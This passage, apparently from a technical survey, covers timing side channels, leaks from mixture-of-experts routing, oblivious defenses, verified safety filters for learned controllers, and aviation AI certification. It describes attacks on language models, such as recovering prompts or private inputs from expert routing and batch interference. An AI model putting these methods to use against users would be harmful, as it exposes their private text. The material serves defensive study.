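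Memory addresses also leak information about the input. A program that reads entry i of a table reveals i to anyone watching the addresses. To hide i, the program can read every entry and use a mask to keep only the one it needs, so a table with 16 entries takes 16 reads instead of one.

Compilers can undo these precautions. Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries in thousands of combinations of compiler, settings and processor type. They ran the compiled code with different secret keys and compared the traces. In several libraries, the compiled code had branches or memory accesses that depended on the key, although the source code had none. In one case, the source had been formally proven free of such leaks. The comparison used only eight runs per test, so it could find leaks but not rule them out.

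Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents a remedy, a new instruction to the compiler to keep a particular selection branch-free at every stage of optimisation. The feature was not yet ready in May 2026. LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) records a run of about 88,000 automated tests in which only the test of the new feature failed.

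### Instructions whose time depends on their operands

A program that avoids secret-dependent branches and memory addresses can still leak secrets, because some processors take longer to divide or multiply certain numbers. Constant-time code must therefore also avoid variable-time arithmetic on secrets, according to *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025). The KyberSlash attack recovered a private key from the time taken by a single division instruction.

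Programmers used to read manuals or time existing chips to find instructions whose timing doesn't depend on their operands, but neither method covered future chips. Intel and Arm now offer processor modes that guarantee this property for a list of instructions. RISC-V, an open processor standard, has a similar list that applies without switching on a mode. Intel's and RISC-V's lists have stayed essentially the same since publication, but Arm has removed instructions from its list several times, so code that was safe under an older version may no longer have a guarantee.

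The slides for *Let's DOIT* note that Intel's list of instructions with data-independent timing excludes division, rotation and all floating-point operations. A neural network that uses floating-point numbers therefore has no guarantee of data-independent timing on an Intel processor, however regular its forward pass is. An integer network could have that guarantee if it used only listed instructions. Checking this by hand is tedious, and ordinary compilers don't track which data is secret. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues therefore extended the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, to reject any program that applies an unlisted instruction to a secret.

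Even the listed instructions can leak information about their data through timing, because modern processors change their clock frequency, and the change can depend on the data they are processing. Intel's mode does not guarantee protection against this.

### Checking a processor by comparing two runs

Deutschmann and colleagues verify the hardware itself by considering two copies of a circuit that start in the same state and receive the same control signals but different data. The circuit is data-oblivious if the control outputs of the two copies always match. Checking this directly would mean following both copies for as long as data can take to affect an output, which is too much work for a large processor.

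They reduce the problem to a single clock cycle by dividing the circuit's internal state into a control part c and a data part d. For copies 1 and 2, with c′ as the control part one cycle later, the property is:

If c₁ = c₂ and the control inputs agree, then c₁′ = c₂′ and the control outputs agree, whatever the data.

If the control parts of the two copies agree after a reset, this property preserves that agreement from each cycle to the next, so they never diverge. A multiplier with a shortcut for zero fails the test. If one copy is about to compute 0 × 5 and the other 3 × 5, then one cycle later the first signals that its result is ready and the second does not.

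The engineer finds the right division of the state with the help of a property checker, a program that either proves such a statement or returns a counterexample:

1. Treat every internal signal as control.
2. Ask the checker whether different data can make any control signal or control output differ after one cycle.
3. If a control output differs, or a signal that really does control timing, report a leak. If the signal only stores data, move it to the data part and return to step 2.
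4. When the checker finds no more differences, confirm that the control parts agree after a reset.

Some counterexamples start from states that the circuit can never reach. The engineer has to exclude these states with extra conditions, which the checker also proves. Wrongly labelling a control signal as data can't produce a false proof, because the difference keeps spreading until it reaches a control output. In a circuit for the hash function SHA-512, 32 of the 37 internal signals held only data, and the other five determined the timing. An experienced user could complete that proof in less than an hour.

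The single-cycle version made the biggest difference for BOOM, a processor that reorders instructions to run faster and has more than 500,000 bits of state. Some proofs that followed the processor over several cycles took more than 20 hours. After the team also replaced complex parts such as the caches with simplified stand-ins, the single-cycle proofs took five seconds each.

| Design | Proved independent of the data | Found to depend on the data |
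| --- | --- | --- |
| Three hash and two AES encryption circuits | all timing | nothing |
| Featherweight RISC-V | addition, multiplication, division | shifts, branches |
| Ibex, normal mode | addition, shifts | multiplication, division, branches, misaligned memory accesses |
| Ibex, data-independent mode | all arithmetic, branches | misaligned memory accesses |
| SCARV | all integer arithmetic | branches, loads, stores |
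| CVA6 | addition, shifts, multiplication | division, branches, loads, stores |
| BOOM | addition, shifts, multiplication | division, square roots, branches |

Some of these results contradict what programmers usually assume. Shifts are considered safe in constant-time code, but Featherweight RISC-V shifts a number by one bit per cycle, so longer shifts take more time. On SCARV, even the value a program stores can affect timing, because some addresses control a timer. In Ibex's data-independent mode, a memory access that straddles two words still causes two requests instead of one. Ibex's developers clarified the documentation and agreed to consider a fix.

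BOOM's floating-point additions and multiplications take a fixed time, but they can set an exception flag that later instructions can read. Deutschmann and colleagues therefore don't count them as data-oblivious, although a program that never reads the flag could use them safely. The team didn't examine BOOM's memory accesses.

### Mixture-of-experts models read different memory for different text

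A dense network on such hardware would reveal almost nothing about its input. A mixture of experts is different by design, because it sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In each layer, a learned router turns the token's internal representation h into a score for every expert,

p = softmax(Wh),

and the token goes to the k experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 routed experts per layer and uses six of them for each token. Each expert has its own weights in its own part of memory, so the text determines which addresses the model reads and how much work each expert does.

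*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of tokens each expert receives depends on the subject of the prompt. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 received significantly different numbers of tokens for medical prompts about the common cold than for prompts about haemophilia. Between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, 85 experts differed significantly.

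They then measured the patterns indirectly, through shared caches, memory management and the performance counters of graphics processors. Their attacks inferred private inputs in healthcare records with 99.8% success and reconstructed model responses with 92.8% success. The attacker had to run a program on the same machine as the model, use the same model library and study the model's routing on known text beforehand. For attacks on ordinary processors, the program also had to share a core with the model.

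Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how much text an attacker who already knows the routing can recover. They used gpt-oss-20b, a model with 24 layers that chooses four of 32 experts in each. They trained a second network on 100 million tokens of web text to predict the text from the expert selections alone. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that used one token's expert selections at a time recovered 63.1%.

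A rough count shows why so much is recoverable. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so the choice can reveal up to about 15 bits per layer, or 363 bits over all 24 layers. The model uses some choices far more often than others, which lowers the bound to 206 bits, and the true figure is lower still because the layers reveal some of the same information. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits.

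These results assume that the attacker sees every selection in every layer without error. Randomly changing some selections reduced the attack's accuracy but did not remove the leak. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder trained on one model family works on another, or how well the attack works on long documents. They recommend protecting records of expert selections as carefully as the text. This also applies to logs and to traffic between machines, where an attacker might see the selections without measuring timing.

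Power saving can also expose routing. Some Intel processors contain a matrix unit that partly switches off when idle, and Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that waking it can add up to 20,000 cycles to one instruction. A program on the same core can therefore detect how recently another program used the unit. In a model whose experts differed in size, this revealed the chosen expert every time. This signal disappears if the experts all do the same amount of work, although their memory addresses still differ.

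### When requests in one batch affect each other

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection: each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. For a batch of B requests with L tokens each and N experts, every expert processes exactly

K = B × L × γ / N

tokens, where γ is the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 160. The number of tokens per expert no longer depends on the text, so counting them reveals nothing.

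When an expert has limited capacity, tokens from different requests compete for places. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and Alice's tokens score 0.6 and 0.5. If the highest score in Bob's request is 0.4, the expert takes both of Alice's tokens. If it is 0.7, the expert drops her second token, which may change her answer. Alice's output therefore carries information about Bob's text. Unlike batch-dependent rounding, this would happen even with exact arithmetic.

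In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues used this effect to recover 996 of 1,000 common English words from another user's request. The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could repeatedly place requests alongside the same secret message. They tested only the first two layers of a Mixtral model that they had changed to expert-choice routing, limited guesses to 27 characters and rounded the router's numbers to make ties more likely. They considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time. Routing each user's tokens independently of other users' tokens would remove the interference.

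### The price of hiding the routing

The simplest way to hide which experts a token needs is to run all of them and keep only the relevant results, just as reading a whole table hides which entry was needed. For gpt-oss-20b, this would take eight times as much expert computation. *SecMoE* (2026) avoids running every expert by selecting the expert's weights under encryption, so the server evaluates only one expert without learning which one.

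Padding is another option, and *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured its overhead. The paper's system analyses DNA with a 24-layer model that routes each token to two of eight experts. The user's computer runs the router and sends encrypted tokens to the servers that hold the experts. The servers can't read the tokens, but they need to know how many to process. A simple classifier using only these counts identified the source genome among 16 taxa with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

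Padding adds dummy tokens so that the counts reveal less. A sequence of 1,024 tokens produces 2,048 assignments per layer, and the system sends them in blocks of 256 slots. Suppose the eight experts receive 400, 330, 290, 270, 240, 210, 180 and 128 tokens:

- Without further padding, the first four need two blocks each and the others one, or 12 blocks in total. An observer sees which experts were busier.
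- With partial padding, every expert gets as many blocks as the busiest one, or 16 in total. An observer sees only that the maximum was two.
- With full padding, every expert gets enough blocks for all 1,024 tokens, or 32 in total. An observer sees the same numbers for every sequence of this length.

The measured costs are close to those in this example:

| Sequence length | Padding | Genome identified | Slots sent |
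| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 tokens | blocks of 256 only | 54.9% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 tokens | partial, blocks of 256 | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| 1,024 tokens | partial, blocks of 16 | 25.0% | 0.95 |
| 1,024 tokens | full | 6.25% (chance) | 2.71 |
| 4,096 tokens | blocks of 256 only | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 tokens | partial, blocks of 256 | 23.3% | 1.22 |
| 4,096 tokens | partial, blocks of 16 | 43.8% | 1.12 |

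Smaller blocks waste fewer slots but reveal the maximum more precisely. Partial padding also protects long sequences less well, so the 8.9% figure doesn't apply to them. Only full padding guarantees that the counts reveal nothing, and it takes as many slots as running every expert on every token.

Partial padding accounted for about a fifth of the time that privacy protection added. A sequence of 1,024 tokens took 1.33 seconds without protection, 6.85 seconds with encryption and 8.23 seconds with encryption and partial padding.

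### Oblivious RAM

Padding works because the designers know the structure of the model. Oblivious RAM, which Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced, hides the memory accesses of any program. It adds reads and writes and keeps moving the data, so an observer learns how many accesses the program makes but not which items it uses.

Path ORAM, a common version of oblivious RAM, stores data blocks in a binary tree and assigns each block to a random leaf. To fetch a block, it reads every node on the path from the root to that leaf, assigns the block to a new random leaf and writes the path back. Fetching the same block twice therefore reads two unrelated paths. In a tree with 20 levels and four blocks per node, each access reads 80 blocks and writes 80, which is a lot for one block but far less than scanning a million.

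A program that uses oblivious RAM isn't data-oblivious in the strict sense, because the addresses it accesses vary from run to run. The variation is random, and its probabilities don't depend on the data. But the number of accesses is still visible, so a loop that runs longer on some inputs leaks information about them. Deutschmann and colleagues note that oblivious RAM therefore wouldn't close the remaining leak in Ibex, where a misaligned access makes two requests instead of one.

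An oblivious design made for one task can be much faster than a general-purpose method such as Path ORAM. TENNOR trains networks with up to hundreds of thousands of output neurons and saves time by updating only a few of them at each step. Which neurons it updates depends on the input, so it hides the selection with oblivious hash tables, oblivious sorting and branch-free code. It processed each batch 13 to 470 times as fast as a version that used Path ORAM, and one training run fell from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

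TENNOR's guarantee covers the algorithm's memory accesses, but it doesn't cover timing or power attacks or extend to the compiled program. The measured version also reveals which input features are non-zero. Hiding this would require processing every feature, including the zeros, and would add at most 0.07% to the running time.

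## Fixed-structure checks around a learned component

For most networks, nobody can prove that the answers are right, and fixing or hiding the network's operations doesn't make them right. An engineer can instead treat the network's output as a proposal and pass it through a small component that is simple enough to verify. That component may limit the output to a safe range, compare it with other channels' outputs, or replace it with the output of a simpler program. The proof then concerns only the small component and holds whatever the network does. Suppose a network now computes the command in the braking pipeline, and the safety filter after it is the check.

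### Clamping a command

Let u be the network's command, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. The simplest check is a clamp:

clamp(u) = min(max(u, 0), 1).

The inner maximum is at least 0, and taking the minimum with 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Nothing in this argument depends on where u came from, so it covers a badly trained network, an unforeseen image and any order of rounding. (A work budget is a clamp too, on the number of items that enter a stage.)

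Programmers often write a clamp as two if-statements:

1. If u < 0, set u to 0.
2. If u > 1, set u to 1.

This code lets NaN through to the brakes unchanged, because both conditions are false for it. A network can easily produce a NaN, for example when a sum overflows to infinity and a later step subtracts infinity from infinity. The proof above covers only real numbers, so it doesn't apply to NaN.

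Testing the clamp on all 2^32 single-precision bit patterns takes about four seconds at a billion tests per second. This exposes the fault because 16,777,214 of the patterns are NaNs. Testing it on random numbers between −10 and 10 would never find the fault.

One repair is to set u to 0 unless u ≥ 0 is true, then set u to 1 unless u ≤ 1 is true. NaN now becomes 0, and the car doesn't brake. With the two checks in the opposite order, NaN becomes 1, and the car brakes as hard as it can. Both versions keep the output between 0 and 1, so the specification also has to define what the car should do when the network outputs NaN. Testing should use the compiled program, because some compiler options speed up arithmetic by assuming NaN never occurs, and the compiler may then delete the repair.

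Even a correct clamp guarantees little here, because a braking command of 0 is within its range even when a pedestrian is standing in the road. A clamp is more useful if its limits depend on the situation. To stop m metres short of an obstacle d metres away, a car travelling at speed v has to brake at v²/(2(d − m)). At 10 m/s, with an obstacle 22 metres away and a margin of 2 metres, that is 2.5 m/s², and the check raises any weaker command to this value. The check can guarantee that the command is strong enough to stop the car in time only if d is correct.

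### Voting among channels

The mid-value voter outputs the median of three readings and is one of the min-max programs that a few binary tests can verify. If at least two readings lie between a lower and an upper limit, so does the median. If the median were below the lower limit, at least two readings would be below it, leaving at most one within the limits. The same argument applies to the upper limit. One channel can therefore be wrong by any amount without pushing the output outside the limits, as long as the other two are within them. For example, given distances of 21, 22 and 400 metres, the voter outputs 22.

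A median voter needs each channel to output a value that has a median, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Three lists of bounding boxes have no median until another program matches the boxes across lists, and that program is data-dependent. The voter also needs a rule for a channel that returns NaN or misses the deadline.

The voter can fail when two of its three channels are wrong. If each channel is wrong with probability p = 1% and the errors are independent, at least two are wrong in 3p² − 2p³ of cases, or about 0.03%. If instead one in ten of each channel's errors affects all three channels at once, these shared errors alone occur in 0.1% of cases and bring the total to about 0.12%. Adding more channels of the same kind can't bring the total below 0.1%.

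Networks trained on similar data are likely to share errors. If the training images contain few people carrying large umbrellas, three networks with different architectures may all miss such a person. If the annotators didn't label people in wheelchairs, all three may learn to ignore them. Using different random starting weights doesn't supply the missing images. A test set from the same source may hide the problem, because it lacks the same cases.

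Engineers can look for shared errors by counting them on separately collected scenes. If two networks are each wrong on 100 of 10,000 scenes and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one scene. If both are wrong on 30, the 0.03% figure is far too optimistic. Replacing one camera network with a radar channel removes some shared causes of error, though heavy rain may still affect both sensors.

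### Filters that solve an optimisation problem

When the network outputs a single command with fixed limits, a clamp returns the permitted value closest to that command. If the filter has to adjust braking and steering together, under constraints that link them, finding the closest permitted combination is an optimisation problem. When the constraints are linear and the distance to the network's command is a sum of squares, this is a quadratic program, and the filter has to solve a new one at every time step.

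Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, present a solver for such problems and test it on cruise control. Their example has no neural network and starts from a desired speed, but the constraint would be the same for a learned controller. A car must stay at least 10 metres behind the one in front. Let b be the gap minus 10 metres, b′ its rate of change and b″ the rate of change of b′. The filter requires

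b″ + 2b′ + b ≥ 0

at all times. To see why this works, let s = b + b′. The requirement is then s′ + s ≥ 0, so s shrinks no faster than e^(−t), and it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. That gives b′ + b ≥ 0, and by the same reasoning b never becomes negative either.

If the car in front holds its speed, b″ is minus the acceleration of the car behind, which therefore can't exceed b + 2b′. In the example the front car travels at 13.89 m/s and the other starts at 20 m/s, so b′ is −6.11. At that closing speed, the limit depends on the gap as follows:

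| Gap | b | Highest permitted acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 90 m | 77.8 m/s², so no limit in practice |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.2 m/s², so the car must brake |
| 15 m | 5 m | −7.2 m/s² |

The car can brake at only about 4 m/s², so the quadratic program in the last row has no solution. Full braking would still work, using about 4.7 of the remaining 5 metres. The filter therefore has to detect quickly that no solution exists so the system can brake fully. When Wu and colleagues weakened the car's brakes slightly, the problem became unsolvable during the run. Their solver detected this, but the two methods in MATLAB's standard solver, quadprog, did not.

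### Fixing the number of iterations

Most solvers improve an approximate answer until its error is small enough, so the number of iterations depends on the problem's data. Engineers can cap the iterations, but the answer at the cap may still be poor. Wu and colleagues call this "cheating" because it bounds the running time but not the quality of the answer.

In their own solver, every iteration shrinks the error by the same factor. For a problem with n variables and constraints in total, scaling makes the error start at no more than n + 1, and each iteration multiplies it by 1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1). Reaching a tolerance of ε therefore takes

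N = ⌈log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))⌉

iterations, where the outer brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and ε = 10^−6, the starting error is 100, each iteration multiplies it by about 0.959, and N = ⌈18.42/0.0423⌉ = 436. Every problem of that size takes 436 iterations, however easy it is. With n = 399 the number rises only to 947, but each iteration solves a system of linear equations that takes about 64 times as much arithmetic.

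The team measured the running time on a desktop computer, using a controller that has to send a command to a model of the AFTI-16 aircraft every 50 milliseconds. The problem gets larger as the controller looks further ahead.

| Steps looked ahead | Time | Average constraint violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

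An engineer can reject 25 steps before the aircraft flies. But the third column shows that a fixed iteration count doesn't guarantee the answer satisfies the constraints. Larger problems are numerically harder, and Wu and colleagues explain that such problems need a smaller tolerance and therefore more time. The team chose 10 steps.

On the cruise-control problem, their solver took 0.065 ± 0.008 milliseconds, while quadprog's two methods took 0.297 ± 0.252 and 0.361 ± 0.196. They describe 0.075 milliseconds as a certified limit, but it is little more than one standard deviation above the average, so it can't serve as a worst-case execution time. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (Wu and Braatz, 2025) ties such certificates to hardware with predictable timing. The solver also isn't quite data-oblivious, because when it solves the linear equations, it swaps rows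 to divide by the largest available number, and which rows it swaps depends on the data.

*A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a later solver for problems whose only constraints are an upper and a lower limit on each variable. On one such problem with 40 variables, an earlier solver with a fixed iteration count took 202 iterations and 3.4 milliseconds, while the new one averaged about 29 iterations and 0.66 milliseconds. The new solver is faster because it takes longer steps when it can and stops as soon as the error is small enough. Its iteration count therefore depends on the data, but has a proven upper bound.

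The paper's formula puts that bound at 343 iterations, although the results list 271. Each iteration solves two systems of equations instead of one, so at the measured speed 343 iterations would take about 7.7 milliseconds. For a filter with a 5-millisecond deadline, the older solver is the better choice, even though it is five times slower on average.

Another approach is to make sure that a solution always exists. *A Parallel Vector-form LDL^⊤ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ1-penalty Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu, Zhou and Braatz, 2024) does this by letting the solver violate constraints at a penalty. This suits a limit set for comfort. If the constraint is the minimum distance to a pedestrian, however, the filter may return a command that violates it, and the system still needs to detect that violation.

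### Switching to a backup controller

A check can also leave the network's command alone until the situation becomes critical, then hand control to a simple backup. Safety Nets switch in this way, from the network to a stored correction. When the backup is a controller, three things need proof:

1. The backup keeps the system safe from every state in some set.
2. If the monitor leaves the network in control at one check, the system will still be in that set at the next, whatever the network commands in between.
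3. The monitor and the switch always finish on time, even if the network returns nothing.

Suppose that the backup brakes at r = 6 m/s² and the obstacle is stationary. The safe set then contains every state in which the distance d is at least v²/(2r). At 50 km/h, that is 16.1 metres. Switching at exactly 16.1 metres would be too late, because the monitor looks only once every T = 0.1 seconds, and the network might accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s² in the meantime. The network may stay in control only if

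d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2r),

which comes to 18.2 metres. If the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the limit rises to 21 metres. The proof then goes from check to check. Either the distance exceeds the limit, and the car will still be able to stop at the next check, or the monitor switches now, while stopping is still possible.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it did so as soon as the distance exceeded the limit again, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating. A second, larger limit for switching back prevents this. Some systems have no obvious backup. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop and wait as a car can.

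### When the check receives the wrong distance

All these proofs concern the numbers that the check receives. In the cruise-control example, a car that is 20 metres behind another must brake at 2.2 m/s². If perception reports that gap as 30 metres, the filter correctly enforces its constraint for the reported gap and permits acceleration of up to 7.8 m/s². If perception misses the other car, the filter has no constraint to enforce.

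A proof about a whole system has to include this error as an assumption. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split such a proof into two parts. A neural-network verifier shows that the network meets a specification, and a proof assistant shows that any controller meeting that specification keeps the system safe. In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The proof shows that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor measuring the car's sideways position is off by at most 0.25 units.

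The figure of 0.25 follows from a short calculation. Let p₀ be the car's previous distance from the centre line and p₁ its current one. With sideways speed v and wind w₁, the car moved to p₁ = p₀ + v + w₁. The controller now adds c to the speed, so the next position is p₂ = p₁ + v + c + w₂. If c were exactly p₀ − 2p₁, almost everything would cancel:

p₂ = p₀ + v − p₁ + w₂ = w₂ − w₁.

The car would end up at most 1 unit from the centre. The specification lets the network's output differ from the ideal value by up to 1.25 units. A sensor error of up to E counts twice through the current reading and once through the previous one. The car is therefore always within

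1 + 1.25 + 3E

units of the centre. The road's edges are 3 units away, so E can be at most 0.25. With an error of 0.5, the car could end up 0.75 units off the road, even though the network still met its specification and every step of the proof was still valid. Holding the network to 0.5 units instead of 1.25 would leave room for sensor errors of up to 0.5.

Daggitt and colleagues checked the argument in four proof assistants. The argument works because an engineer can plausibly bound a position sensor's error. Nobody has such a bound for a pedestrian detector, which may miss a pedestrian entirely.

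Defenders of these checks reply that a check can use independent sensors such as radar instead of the network's perception, and that its limits can allow for errors. Both measures help, but they make the car brake unnecessarily. If perception may overstate a gap by 10 metres, the filter can subtract 10 metres from every reading. A car that is actually 30 metres behind another then has to brake at 2.2 m/s², although the original rule would have let it accelerate.

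Combining sensors involves a similar trade. Suppose that a camera and a radar miss obstacles independently, at the rates in the first two rows:

| The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | Needless stops per 1,000 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the camera reports an obstacle | 1% | 1 |
| the radar reports an obstacle | 2% | 3 |
| either does | 0.02% | up to 4 |
| both do | 2.98% | at most 1 |

The third rule misses far fewer obstacles but can stop the car four times as often as the camera alone. Each needless stop risks a rear-end collision. Similarly, in aviation, the current collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload, according to Christensen and colleagues.

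### Certification at the end of 2026

Aviation authorities grade components by the harm a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. A clamp or a voter is ordinary software, so existing standards cover it at every level. It is harder to determine whether adding one lets the network next to it meet a lower standard.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European and American approaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first not accept machine learning in level A or B components. It also gives a network no credit merely for being part of a larger system, so the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

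Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and it allows for checks around a learned component. Its section on risk mitigation starts from the expectation that engineers won't always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that in such cases EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

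Proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026, and its consultation closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters, describes two relevant proposals. An independent "operational oversight system", much like the monitor above, could take over from the watching human. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also have its required level lowered by one step, unless its failure would be catastrophic. None of this is binding yet. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

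EASA comes closest to accepting an untrusted component with a trusted check when discussing tools. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. A sorting-network search would meet that condition if an exact test checked every result. No independent check can verify every output of a pedestrian detector in use, so the detector would still need qualification.

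The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B.

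The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its first example, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, but the FAA gave the network no relief for being one part of a larger program. The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses on how developers build a network and includes too little about evaluating the deployed one.

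Outside aviation, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in 2024. Among other topics, it covers using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. The two bodies then began work on TS 22440, a specification that is meant to include requirements.
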